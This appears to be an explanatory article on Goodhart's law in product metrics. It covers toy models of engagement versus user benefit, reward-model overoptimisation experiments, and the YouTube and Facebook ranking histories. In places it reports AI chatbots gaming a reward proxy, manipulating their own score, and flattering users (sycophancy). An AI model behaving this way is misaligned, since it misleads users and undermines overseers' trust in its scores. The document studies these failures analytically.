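# Goodhart's law in product metrics for generative AI: when engagement stops tracking user benefit

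## What is Goodhart's law, and what are product metrics supposed to measure?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who proposed it in 1975 while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. He was writing about the money supply, but people have since applied the idea to school tests, hospital targets and software. Companies that run social media feeds, video sites and AI chatbots cannot directly see whether a product benefits its users, so they count clicks, minutes, ratings, finished tasks and return visits instead. These counts are proxies, or countable stand-ins for a goal that is hard to measure. Goodhart's law becomes relevant because the companies then use these proxies to decide how to change the product.

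### Three versions of the law

In 1971 the British monetary authorities gave up direct limits on bank lending and tried to manage the money supply through interest rates. Research at the Bank of England, some of it Goodhart's own, had supported this approach by finding a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and the rate of interest. Within a couple of years that relationship broke down for the measure of money the Bank preferred. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of a paper from a 1975 conference in Sydney, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists this one as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He later described the remark as a jocular footnote. He had based it on a pattern he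 noticed across several countries, where the equation that failed was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, formulated a similar law around the same time. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, and the teaching got worse.

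The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the audit of British universities and condensing a line by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence leaves out Goodhart's reference to statistics and Campbell's to corruption, which is probably why it is quoted so widely. It is also stronger than the original, since Goodhart wrote only that a regularity will "tend to" collapse. Some later definitions are even looser. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, first defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, then quotes Strathern's narrower sentence about targets.

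The differences between Goodhart's and Campbell's laws matter for software. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that breaks down when someone relies on it, even if nobody cheats. Campbell described how people behave under pressure, and included the damage to the activity being measured as well as to the number. The blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes the psychologist Cat Hicks, who thinks people in the technology industry mostly mean Campbell's law when they cite Goodhart's. That is fair for a sales team with a quota. A ranking algorithm that fills a feed with whatever draws clicks is closer to Goodhart's case, because it has no self-interest or intent to deceive.

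### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the name covers. In the paper's set-up, someone has a goal, G, but can observe only a measure, M, so they keep the options for which M is above some threshold. Each mechanism is a different reason why options with a high M may not have a high G.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If M equals G plus random error, the options with the highest M are partly good and partly lucky. Suppose a company tries forty versions of a chatbot's tone and releases the one with the most thumbs-up. That version is probably better than average, but its real advantage is probably smaller than it appeared in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical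 problems about artificial agents, treats it as the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the winner's score accordingly. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because the noise was present before any optimisation and picking the winner still helps on average.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among pupils who use a tutoring app for ten to forty minutes a day, those who use it longer may well learn more. At four hours a day, the extra minutes may come from pupils who are stuck or cannot put the app down. The relationship can fail because the formula describing it was a good approximation only in the middle of the range, or because the underlying process works differently at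 the extreme. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional error because the change can be sharp.

Causal failure happens when a company acts directly on a measure and breaks the link between that measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how language models behave when trained against an imperfect score, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers need more words. If training rewards length, answers get longer without becoming more informative.

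The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if a video site promotes whatever gets clicks, video makers have a reason to use misleading thumbnails, and clicks become a worse measure of which videos people wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term to an AI model that manipulates its own score, so the second party can be the product itself.

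The four often occur together. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which applied the scheme to case studies of AI and online services, argues that current business practices make the failures worse. The failures also differ in how much harm they do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Over-optimisation means that a company pushes a proxy so far that the goal behind it stops improving, as under the weak law, or gets worse, as under the strong one.

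### What companies count, and why

Product metrics are supposed to measure user benefit, which is whatever the product is meant to improve for the person. This could be wellbeing, safety, learning, work done well, or another aim the person would endorse on reflection. Usage logs rarely capture this benefit, and much of it arrives weeks after the session that caused it. Companies therefore rely largely on four kinds of proxy, each of which has a reasonable argument behind it.

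Engagement measures the actions people take on a product or an item in it, such as clicks, replies, messages sent and time spent. For feeds, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define it as an action by a user on an item, and include watch time. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, so part of its evidence is insider reports that outsiders cannot check. The case for using engagement is that attention is scarce and people generally give it to things they value. Engagement data are also available for every user within seconds, at no extra cost. Workshop participants thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were better signs than a passing click that a person would keep using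 the platform.

Return rate, or retention, is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. Engagement is measured on a single post or answer, while return rate describes a person's relationship with the whole product. Coming back can suggest benefit because the person has already tried the product and could have gone elsewhere. A misleading headline that wins one click may well lose the next visit. Companies also value return rate because returning users bring in revenue. Goodhart's law applies when return rate is used as a sign of user benefit, so a company that wants revenue for its own sake is not an example of the law if return rate rises and benefit does not.

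Completion rate is the share of videos, courses, sessions or tasks that people finish, or of AI suggestions that they accept. It is meant to indicate usefulness, since people tend to abandon what is useless to them. When a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, a competent person has looked at it and judged it worth keeping, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than a click.

Approval is a user's immediate verdict on a response, given as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers side by side. The user knows what they meant to ask and can often tell at once whether the answer addressed it. But a thumbs-up button records only the views of users who press it. Cunningham and colleagues point to this selection problem in engagement data generally, and contrast such data with surveys, which can ask a random sample of users about one item. Survey answers are a form of stated preference,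 meaning what people say they want when asked rather than what their behaviour suggests.

All four proxies can be high even when the user doesn't benefit. A student who pastes in a homework question and copies out the answer sends messages, finishes the task, presses thumbs-up and comes back the next evening, but may have learned nothing. A user can also benefit without using the product much. For example, a person who gets one clear answer about a tax form may not open the chatbot again for a year. Neither case proves that the proxies are bad on average. How often such cases occur, and whether optimisation makes them more common, are empirical questions.

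### Four levels of optimisation

Critics often write that a platform "maximises engagement", and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a metric can be a target at one level of an organisation but not at another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four such levels.

| Level | What the metric is used to decide | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | Whether the company or a team is succeeding overall | Daily active users, revenue, quality of content |
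| Holdout goal ("holdback objective") | Whether a team's changes over 6–12 months added up to a gain | Change in daily active users, items viewed or quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | Whether to release one new feature, usually after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, items viewed or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | Which item a given user sees next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

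The ranking formula is the most literal kind of optimisation, since a computer applies it each time someone opens the feed. Its core is usually a weighted sum. In a simplified version, an item's score might be

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × predicted quality,

where each P is a model's estimate of how likely this user is to take that action. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms. The weights are where the company's aims enter, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to choose them so as to maximise long-term retention. Experiments would have to be large and long, and could try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful, but users differ in ways the records do not capture. So even the step from predicted clicks to return visits, both of them things a company can count, involves a good deal of guesswork. The further step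 to user benefit is harder.

Launch tests are A/B tests, in which the company randomly gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The usual launch test is short, so it can miss the harm from a feature that raises clicks for two weeks while slowly putting people off.

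The remedy for that is a holdout, in which the company keeps a random group on an old version for months or years and tracks how the difference between the groups changes. An effect can reverse over that time. In one Facebook holdout that Cunningham and colleagues describe, users whose feeds had fewer filters against clickbait and similar material were more active after a month but less active after two years. Holdouts are slow, so a team that wants to ship this month will have only the launch test to rely on.

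Researchers usually report effects on wellbeing and similar outcomes in standard deviations (SD), so that studies with different questionnaires can be compared. One SD is the typical spread of an outcome between people. If users rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and the SD is 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing and political polarisation by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. By the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and each of them has to answer a survey, which isn't necessary for measuring clicks. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment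 as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Companies thus have a practical reason to steer by engagement, even when their staff sincerely care about benefit, because it is often the only metric that changes clearly in a two-week test.

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a feed's ranking formula is a reward model. To build one, a company collects many examples of which of two answers to the same question people preferred, and trains a model to predict those preferences. The reward model can then score new answers without anyone having to rate them, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The training therefore directly raises predicted approval, and approval is itself a proxy for benefit.

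Any consistent quirk in people's preferences can pass into the chatbot this way. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training will then produce more of it. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. Sycophancy became widely known as a product failure in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

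## Why can a metric that tracks benefit stop doing so once it is optimised?

A proxy that tracks user benefit can stop tracking it, or even start moving in the opposite direction, even if nobody cheats and every click is counted correctly. A small model with made-up numbers shows how.

### A worked example

Suppose every item a system could show, whether a video or a chatbot's answer, has two properties. Quality, Q, is what the person gains from it. Temptation, T, is its pull on attention regardless of any gain, as with a cliffhanger or a flattering remark. Both raise engagement, but temptation also costs the user something:

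engagement: E = Q + T

benefit: V = Q − kT

The constant k is the harm done by each unit of temptation. Let Q and T be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with mean zero, so the average item scores zero on everything.

What matters is the slope of V on E, meaning the average change in benefit for each extra unit of engagement. A slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. Because Q and T are independent, the cross terms drop out:

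slope = Cov(Q − kT, Q + T) / Var(Q + T) = (Var Q − k Var T) / (Var Q + Var T)

If k = 0.5 and Q and T each have an SD of 1, the slope is (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25, so engagement is a weak but real proxy for benefit. If the company shows only the top 1% of items by engagement, their average engagement is 3.77 and their average benefit is a quarter of that, +0.94. Stricter selection raises the average benefit further, to +1.19 for the top 0.1%.

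Now suppose the system can change the pool of items as well as pick from it. Video makers copy whatever the site promotes, or training changes a chatbot's answers, and some of the new items are far more tempting than any before. If the SD of T rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the slope becomes (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2.

| | Original pool | Pool with more tempting items |
|---|---|---|
| SD of quality | 1 | 1 |
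| SD of temptation | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of benefit on engagement | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Correlation of benefit and engagement | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Top 1% by engagement: mean engagement | 3.77 | 5.96 |
| Top 1% by engagement: mean quality | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Top 1% by engagement: mean temptation | 1.88 | 4.77 |
| Top 1% by engagement: mean benefit | +0.94 | −1.19 |

Engagement with the chosen items has risen by more than half, which would count as a success in any launch test, while their benefit has gone from clearly positive to clearly negative. A positive correlation before optimisation therefore does not guarantee one after it. A company that surveyed its users at the start would have found the correlation of +0.32 and correctly concluded that engagement tracked benefit, but only for the original pool of items, which no longer exists. The correlation turns negative once k Var T exceeds Var Q, which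 here means an SD of temptation above 1.41.

The reversal occurs only if temptation is harmful, not merely irrelevant. If k = 0, T is plain noise and the slope is Var Q / (Var Q + Var T), which can shrink towards zero but never turn negative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives this case and concludes that independent normal noise alone could not have caused the eventual fall in true quality in its experiments.

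Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study the more general case in which the goal and the discrepancy (the measure minus the goal) are both normally distributed and may be related. They prove that if the goal varies more than the discrepancy, stricter selection on the measure keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation among the selected items falls to zero. They call this benign. The worked example doesn't meet their condition, because its discrepancy, 1.5T, has an SD of 1.5 while benefit has an SD of 1.12, so its slope can take either sign.

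Assuming normal distributions is also lenient, because extreme values are very rare in them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy between measure and goal has a heavier tail than the goal, so that very large errors occasionally occur, the correlation can become negative among the top-scoring items even in a fixed pool. By their rule of thumb for such cases, a company would need a correlation of about 0.99995 between measure and goal to select the top 1% safely, and with a correlation of 0.9 it should select at least the top half. Whether engagement data have such tails is an empirical question.

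### Users who want two things at once

The worked example assumes that temptation draws people in and harms them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how that could happen even when a company sincerely wants its users to be happy. It compares the user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

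In their model each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the user's benefit is whatever the reflective side values. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side is hooked, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The reflective side decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows how easily the impulsive side gets hooked. If the user does open the app, the averages are

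session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part in which the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness". It lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

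| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A company that raised p step by step would see sessions get longer in every test until, just past 0.8, the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when moreishness is the only thing the company can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit.

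In this model, engagement and benefit rise together if the company raises v and q while p stays at zero, but session length alone can't show whether this is why sessions have lengthened. In mixed cases, more moreish items are also more valuable, so benefit rises with engagement up to a point and then falls. A second theorem shows that where the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of tutorials where one short video would do. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

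The paper has no data on how moreish any actual feed is. It also leaves out habit formation and assumes that users judge correctly, on average, what a visit will be worth to them. Without that assumption, the problem would probably be worse, because people who overrate a product would keep coming back even though it left them worse off.

### Choosing between items

A related model looks at which item a person picks instead of how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an "enrichment" value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a separate temptation value. The user picks the option with the highest score:

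choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

One of the options is always something off the platform, such as studying, sleeping or gambling. Ratings follow the same formula but with a larger λ, because rating something takes more thought than clicking on it. This assumption matters because it lets a company tell the two values apart. An item that people often choose but then rate poorly is probably tempting.

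In Anwar and colleagues' model, a tempting item harms a user only by crowding out a better one. Adding a single recommendation can therefore leave the user arbitrarily worse off, whereas in standard models an extra option is harmless because the user can ignore it. Recommending only worthy items fails too, because people don't choose them. One of the researchers, for example, once rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. The researchers prove that the best policy is to recommend in each round the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, given what the user will actually choose after seeing it. A dull item can be the best recommendation if it leads a student to go back to revising.

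They tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it beat every alternative. Whether recommending by predicted clicks helped or harmed users depended on what they would otherwise have done. When the platform's items were more enriching than outside activities, recommending by clicks gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, because it kept them away from those activities. When the outside activities were better, it drew users away from them. A further test used MovieLens film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation had no effect on ratings. In both tests, users behaved according to the model's assumptions, so the results support the method only if the model is right.

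Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what they value most. Engagement counts each choice once, whether the user mildly likes the item or loves it. The platform shows two items at a time. Popular items have the same positive base value for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, which averages to zero, the same as not using the platform. (This p is unrelated to moreishness.) The platform can learn who the niche fans are only by showing users niche items and watching what they choose.

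The main theorem is that, if niche fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. Most people would skip them, and the fans are quite likely to click on something popular anyway. Besbes and his co-authors compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then stops showing niche items to users who don't like them. The results depend on the discount factor, the weight the platform gives each period relative to the one before.

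| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A forward-looking platform can therefore achieve near-optimal engagement and near-optimal benefit together. The loss from exploring comes early and soon ends for most users, while the fans' gain lasts. This is encouraging because the company never has to measure benefit to achieve it. But a team that ships only what raises engagement would reject the better policy, because that policy produces slightly less engagement at every discount factor in the table.

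The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that a niche item is worth more to its fans when fewer users are fans. If 1% of users are fans, each niche item is worth 99 to them, while a popular item is worth 1, so a few very satisfied users account for the whole 53%. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that didn't know the distribution in advance. When strong niche tastes were rare, they again found large gains in benefit for tiny losses in engagement. The result does not extend to moreishness, though. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the company doesn't know why people stay, and showing them a wider range of items doesn't reveal the reason.

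### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known experiments on this effect in chatbots come from 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used its ratings to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

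They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far the answers had moved from where they began, the researchers used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these curves:

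best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the rate at which it erodes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

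Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline milder. Collecting fresh feedback during training should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final score, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

These experiments used very old models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same general pattern. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The effect of size depends on which model is made larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier results and reports that larger reward models are more resistant to over-optimisation. It also reports that, under methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward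 model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more thoroughly, and end up with a higher proxy score and a lower true one.

The most direct successor asks how much more preference data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory says that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in line with

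√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the company allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is small, the company is not making full use of its data. If K is much larger than log M, it has run out of information about what people prefer, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M did about equally well.

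Under this formula, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only about 40%. A company with a very large stock of user feedback can safely optimise harder than one with little, but its advantage is much smaller than the difference in data.

### Two gaps

All of these experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its set-up leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. When a company trains a chatbot to be engaging, there are likewise two gaps between the score it optimises and the user's benefit.

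The prediction gap is between the reward model's scores and engagement. It appears when an answer scores highly but the users who receive it don't reply more or stay longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports an example from one version of Meta's character chatbots. The reward model scored that version's answers higher 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The benefit gap is between engagement and what the user gains. Better reward models, more data and fresh feedback on engagement all narrow the prediction gap, but they don't narrow the benefit gap and can make its consequences worse.

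In the worked example, suppose the company uses a reward model's score to pick the top 1% of answers from the pool in which temptation has an SD of 2. An early reward model's score might reflect quality but not temptation at all. Later models' scores reflect more of what makes people engage.

| What the reward model measures | Correlation with engagement | Mean engagement of top 1% | Mean benefit of top 1% |
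|---|---|---|---|
| Q (quality only) | 0.45 | 2.67 | +2.67 |
| Q + 0.5T | 0.95 | 5.65 | 0.00 |
| Q + T (engagement exactly) | 1.00 | 5.96 | −1.19 |

With each step, the reward model predicts engagement better and engagement rises, which the company counts as improvement. Benefit falls at the same time, because the early model's failure to detect some sources of engagement had been protecting users.

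This outcome isn't inevitable. If the early reward model had captured only temptation, the top 1% would have had a mean benefit of −2.67, and training the model to predict engagement fully would have raised it to −1.19. Removing random error from the reward model also helps users in the original pool, where engagement and benefit are positively related. So whether closing the prediction gap helps or harms users depends on what the reward model was missing. A company can't learn this from engagement data, because engagement improves either way.

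### When users learn and leave

A natural objection is that people notice when a product wastes their time and stop using it, so a company that relied too heavily on temptation would lose its users and have to correct course.

The objection is right about the worst cases. Users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues do leave in those cases, so none of them expects to lose by opening the app. But the option to leave guarantees them only a minimum benefit. At a moreishness of 0.75, the user in the earlier table still comes back, for a quarter of the benefit the same content could give without the moreishness. Similarly, users in the worked example whose alternative is worth zero would abandon a product with an average benefit of −1.19. They would stay with one that gave +0.94, even though picking the top 1% of the original pool by benefit itself would give them +2.98.

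A company can still learn from users' departures if it counts them. As a product gets more moreish, users with better alternatives leave first, so minutes per active user go up while the number of active users goes down. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching both figures for this reason. By the same reasoning, return visits are, at least in theory, a better signal of users' considered choices than session length.

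The threat of users leaving is more likely to change what a company does if users react strongly to changes in satisfaction. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that chooses between content that earns money now and content that builds satisfaction. Satisfied users are more likely to stay, while dissatisfied users leave but may return. The platform invests in satisfaction when a small improvement greatly increases future use. It can also invest more when users who leave are harder to win back. This "friction" lowers the platform's revenue, but it also makes each departure more costly. One source of friction is a much more addictive rival, because users who switch to it are less likely to return.

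Competition helps only if users can tell which product is better. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) analyses a market in which several platforms report how relevant their own items are to a user's request. If nobody checks the reports, every platform exaggerating as much as it can is an equilibrium, and the advantage of having more platforms to choose from can disappear. No platform would gain by being the first to stop exaggerating, but the proof doesn't show that real platforms would reach this equilibrium.

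The objection therefore holds best where people feel the result soon and have a good alternative, and where the company looks far enough ahead to care about losing them. A navigation app that sends drivers the wrong way will soon lose them. The objection is much weaker where the benefit is hard for users to judge. A student who copies homework answers from a chatbot may not discover how little they learned until the exam.

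## How did feeds and video sites drift from their goals?

Mathematical models show how a proxy can fail, but not how often this happens in real products. The best-documented cases are YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where what each company wanted from its ranking system can be compared with what it got, using company statements, leaked memos and outside experiments. Much of this evidence comes from interested parties, including companies defending their products and critics or litigants attacking them.

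### YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

YouTube aimed to recommend videos that people would find worth watching, and it first used clicks as a proxy for that. Until 2012, its search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommendation system, described the flaw in an article that YouTube published in 2021. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another, with each click counted as a success, and find only other fans talking about the match in their bedrooms.

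Some video makers took advantage of YouTube's old system for suggesting videos. When YouTube explained the new system to creators in 2012, it admitted that the old one had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and joked about "cleavage thumbnails". The new system favoured videos that increased total watch time, and YouTube soon ranked search results the same way. Views fell by 20% immediately, while watch time rose. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention also increased in the long run, so the change seems to have helped by a measure other than watch time.

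YouTube's own argument for the change was weaker. "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier," the company wrote, citing longer average viewing as a sign of better recommendations. But the system was now selecting for watch time, so longer viewing showed only that the optimisation was working. In response to the new target, some video makers shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach was reliable, because it measured how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

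Watch time also became YouTube's main goal. The investor John Doerr describes this in his management book *Measure What Matters*, and the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* summarises his account. In 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of one billion hours a day, about ten times the level at the time, and they reached it in October 2016. Fortune (2019) reported that such metrics guided most business and technical decisions at YouTube, including how it paid its staff.

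By then YouTube had reason to think that some minutes were worth more than others. In 2015 it noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Goodrow's example was staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language, much like the moreishness in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In January 2017, according to Arab News, YouTube started using a large continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. The survey asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer.

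Satisfaction was also an imperfect proxy. As Goodrow pointed out, a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube assesses accuracy separately. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and YouTube uses their judgements to train a model to recognise "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules. In 2019 YouTube began demoting these videos, and the time US viewers spent watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The demotion did what YouTube intended, but this figure doesn't measure whether viewers were better off.

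Some critics blame watch time for radicalising viewers. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* collects individual accounts from people who say that YouTube's recommendations drew them into far-right politics. However, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites several later studies in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The evidence that recommendations radicalised viewers on a large scale is therefore much weaker than the evidence that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails.

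A more recent YouTube experiment shows that a company can optimise for satisfaction and still go wrong by measuring it too narrowly. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ranks videos by their predicted contribution to long-term satisfaction. For each suggested video, the system predicts how satisfied the viewer will be if they choose it and how satisfied they will be if they ignore the list, perhaps to search for something else. In one test, the researchers set the second prediction to zero, as if viewers who ignored the list would get nothing from the site. The satisfaction credited to suggestions on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the company's overall satisfaction metric fell by 0.46%, because the altered system gave too much weight to videos that people were likely to click on, even when they would have found something about as good without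 them.

### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would prioritize posts that led friends and family to interact. The stated goal was wellbeing, as research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with one another. Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article about leaked internal documents, report a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

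The proxy for both goals was a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook's staff chose the point values in little more than a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, so the score partly reflected what would keep people posting.

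| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (for example, at least five different words) | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If 50 of a woman's friends like her holiday photo, it earns 50 points. A news link on which two members of a group exchange ten angry comments earns 10 × 30 × 0.5 = 150. Ten insults earn as many points as ten messages of condolence. The formula also departed from the survey in places. Many respondents put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without a comment earned as much as five likes.

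Facebook used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric to set the News Feed team's goal, to choose which posts the feed favoured, and to judge new features, which managers could reject for reducing MSI. Few decisions therefore relied on any other measure that might have revealed a problem.

By Facebook's commercial measures the change succeeded, at least initially. Comments fell more slowly, and in most tests more people used the site each day. Sources differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report a decline, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a 2019 research note that Metz quotes lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. But in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by September they had chosen a mixture of MSI and video for 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased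 visits.

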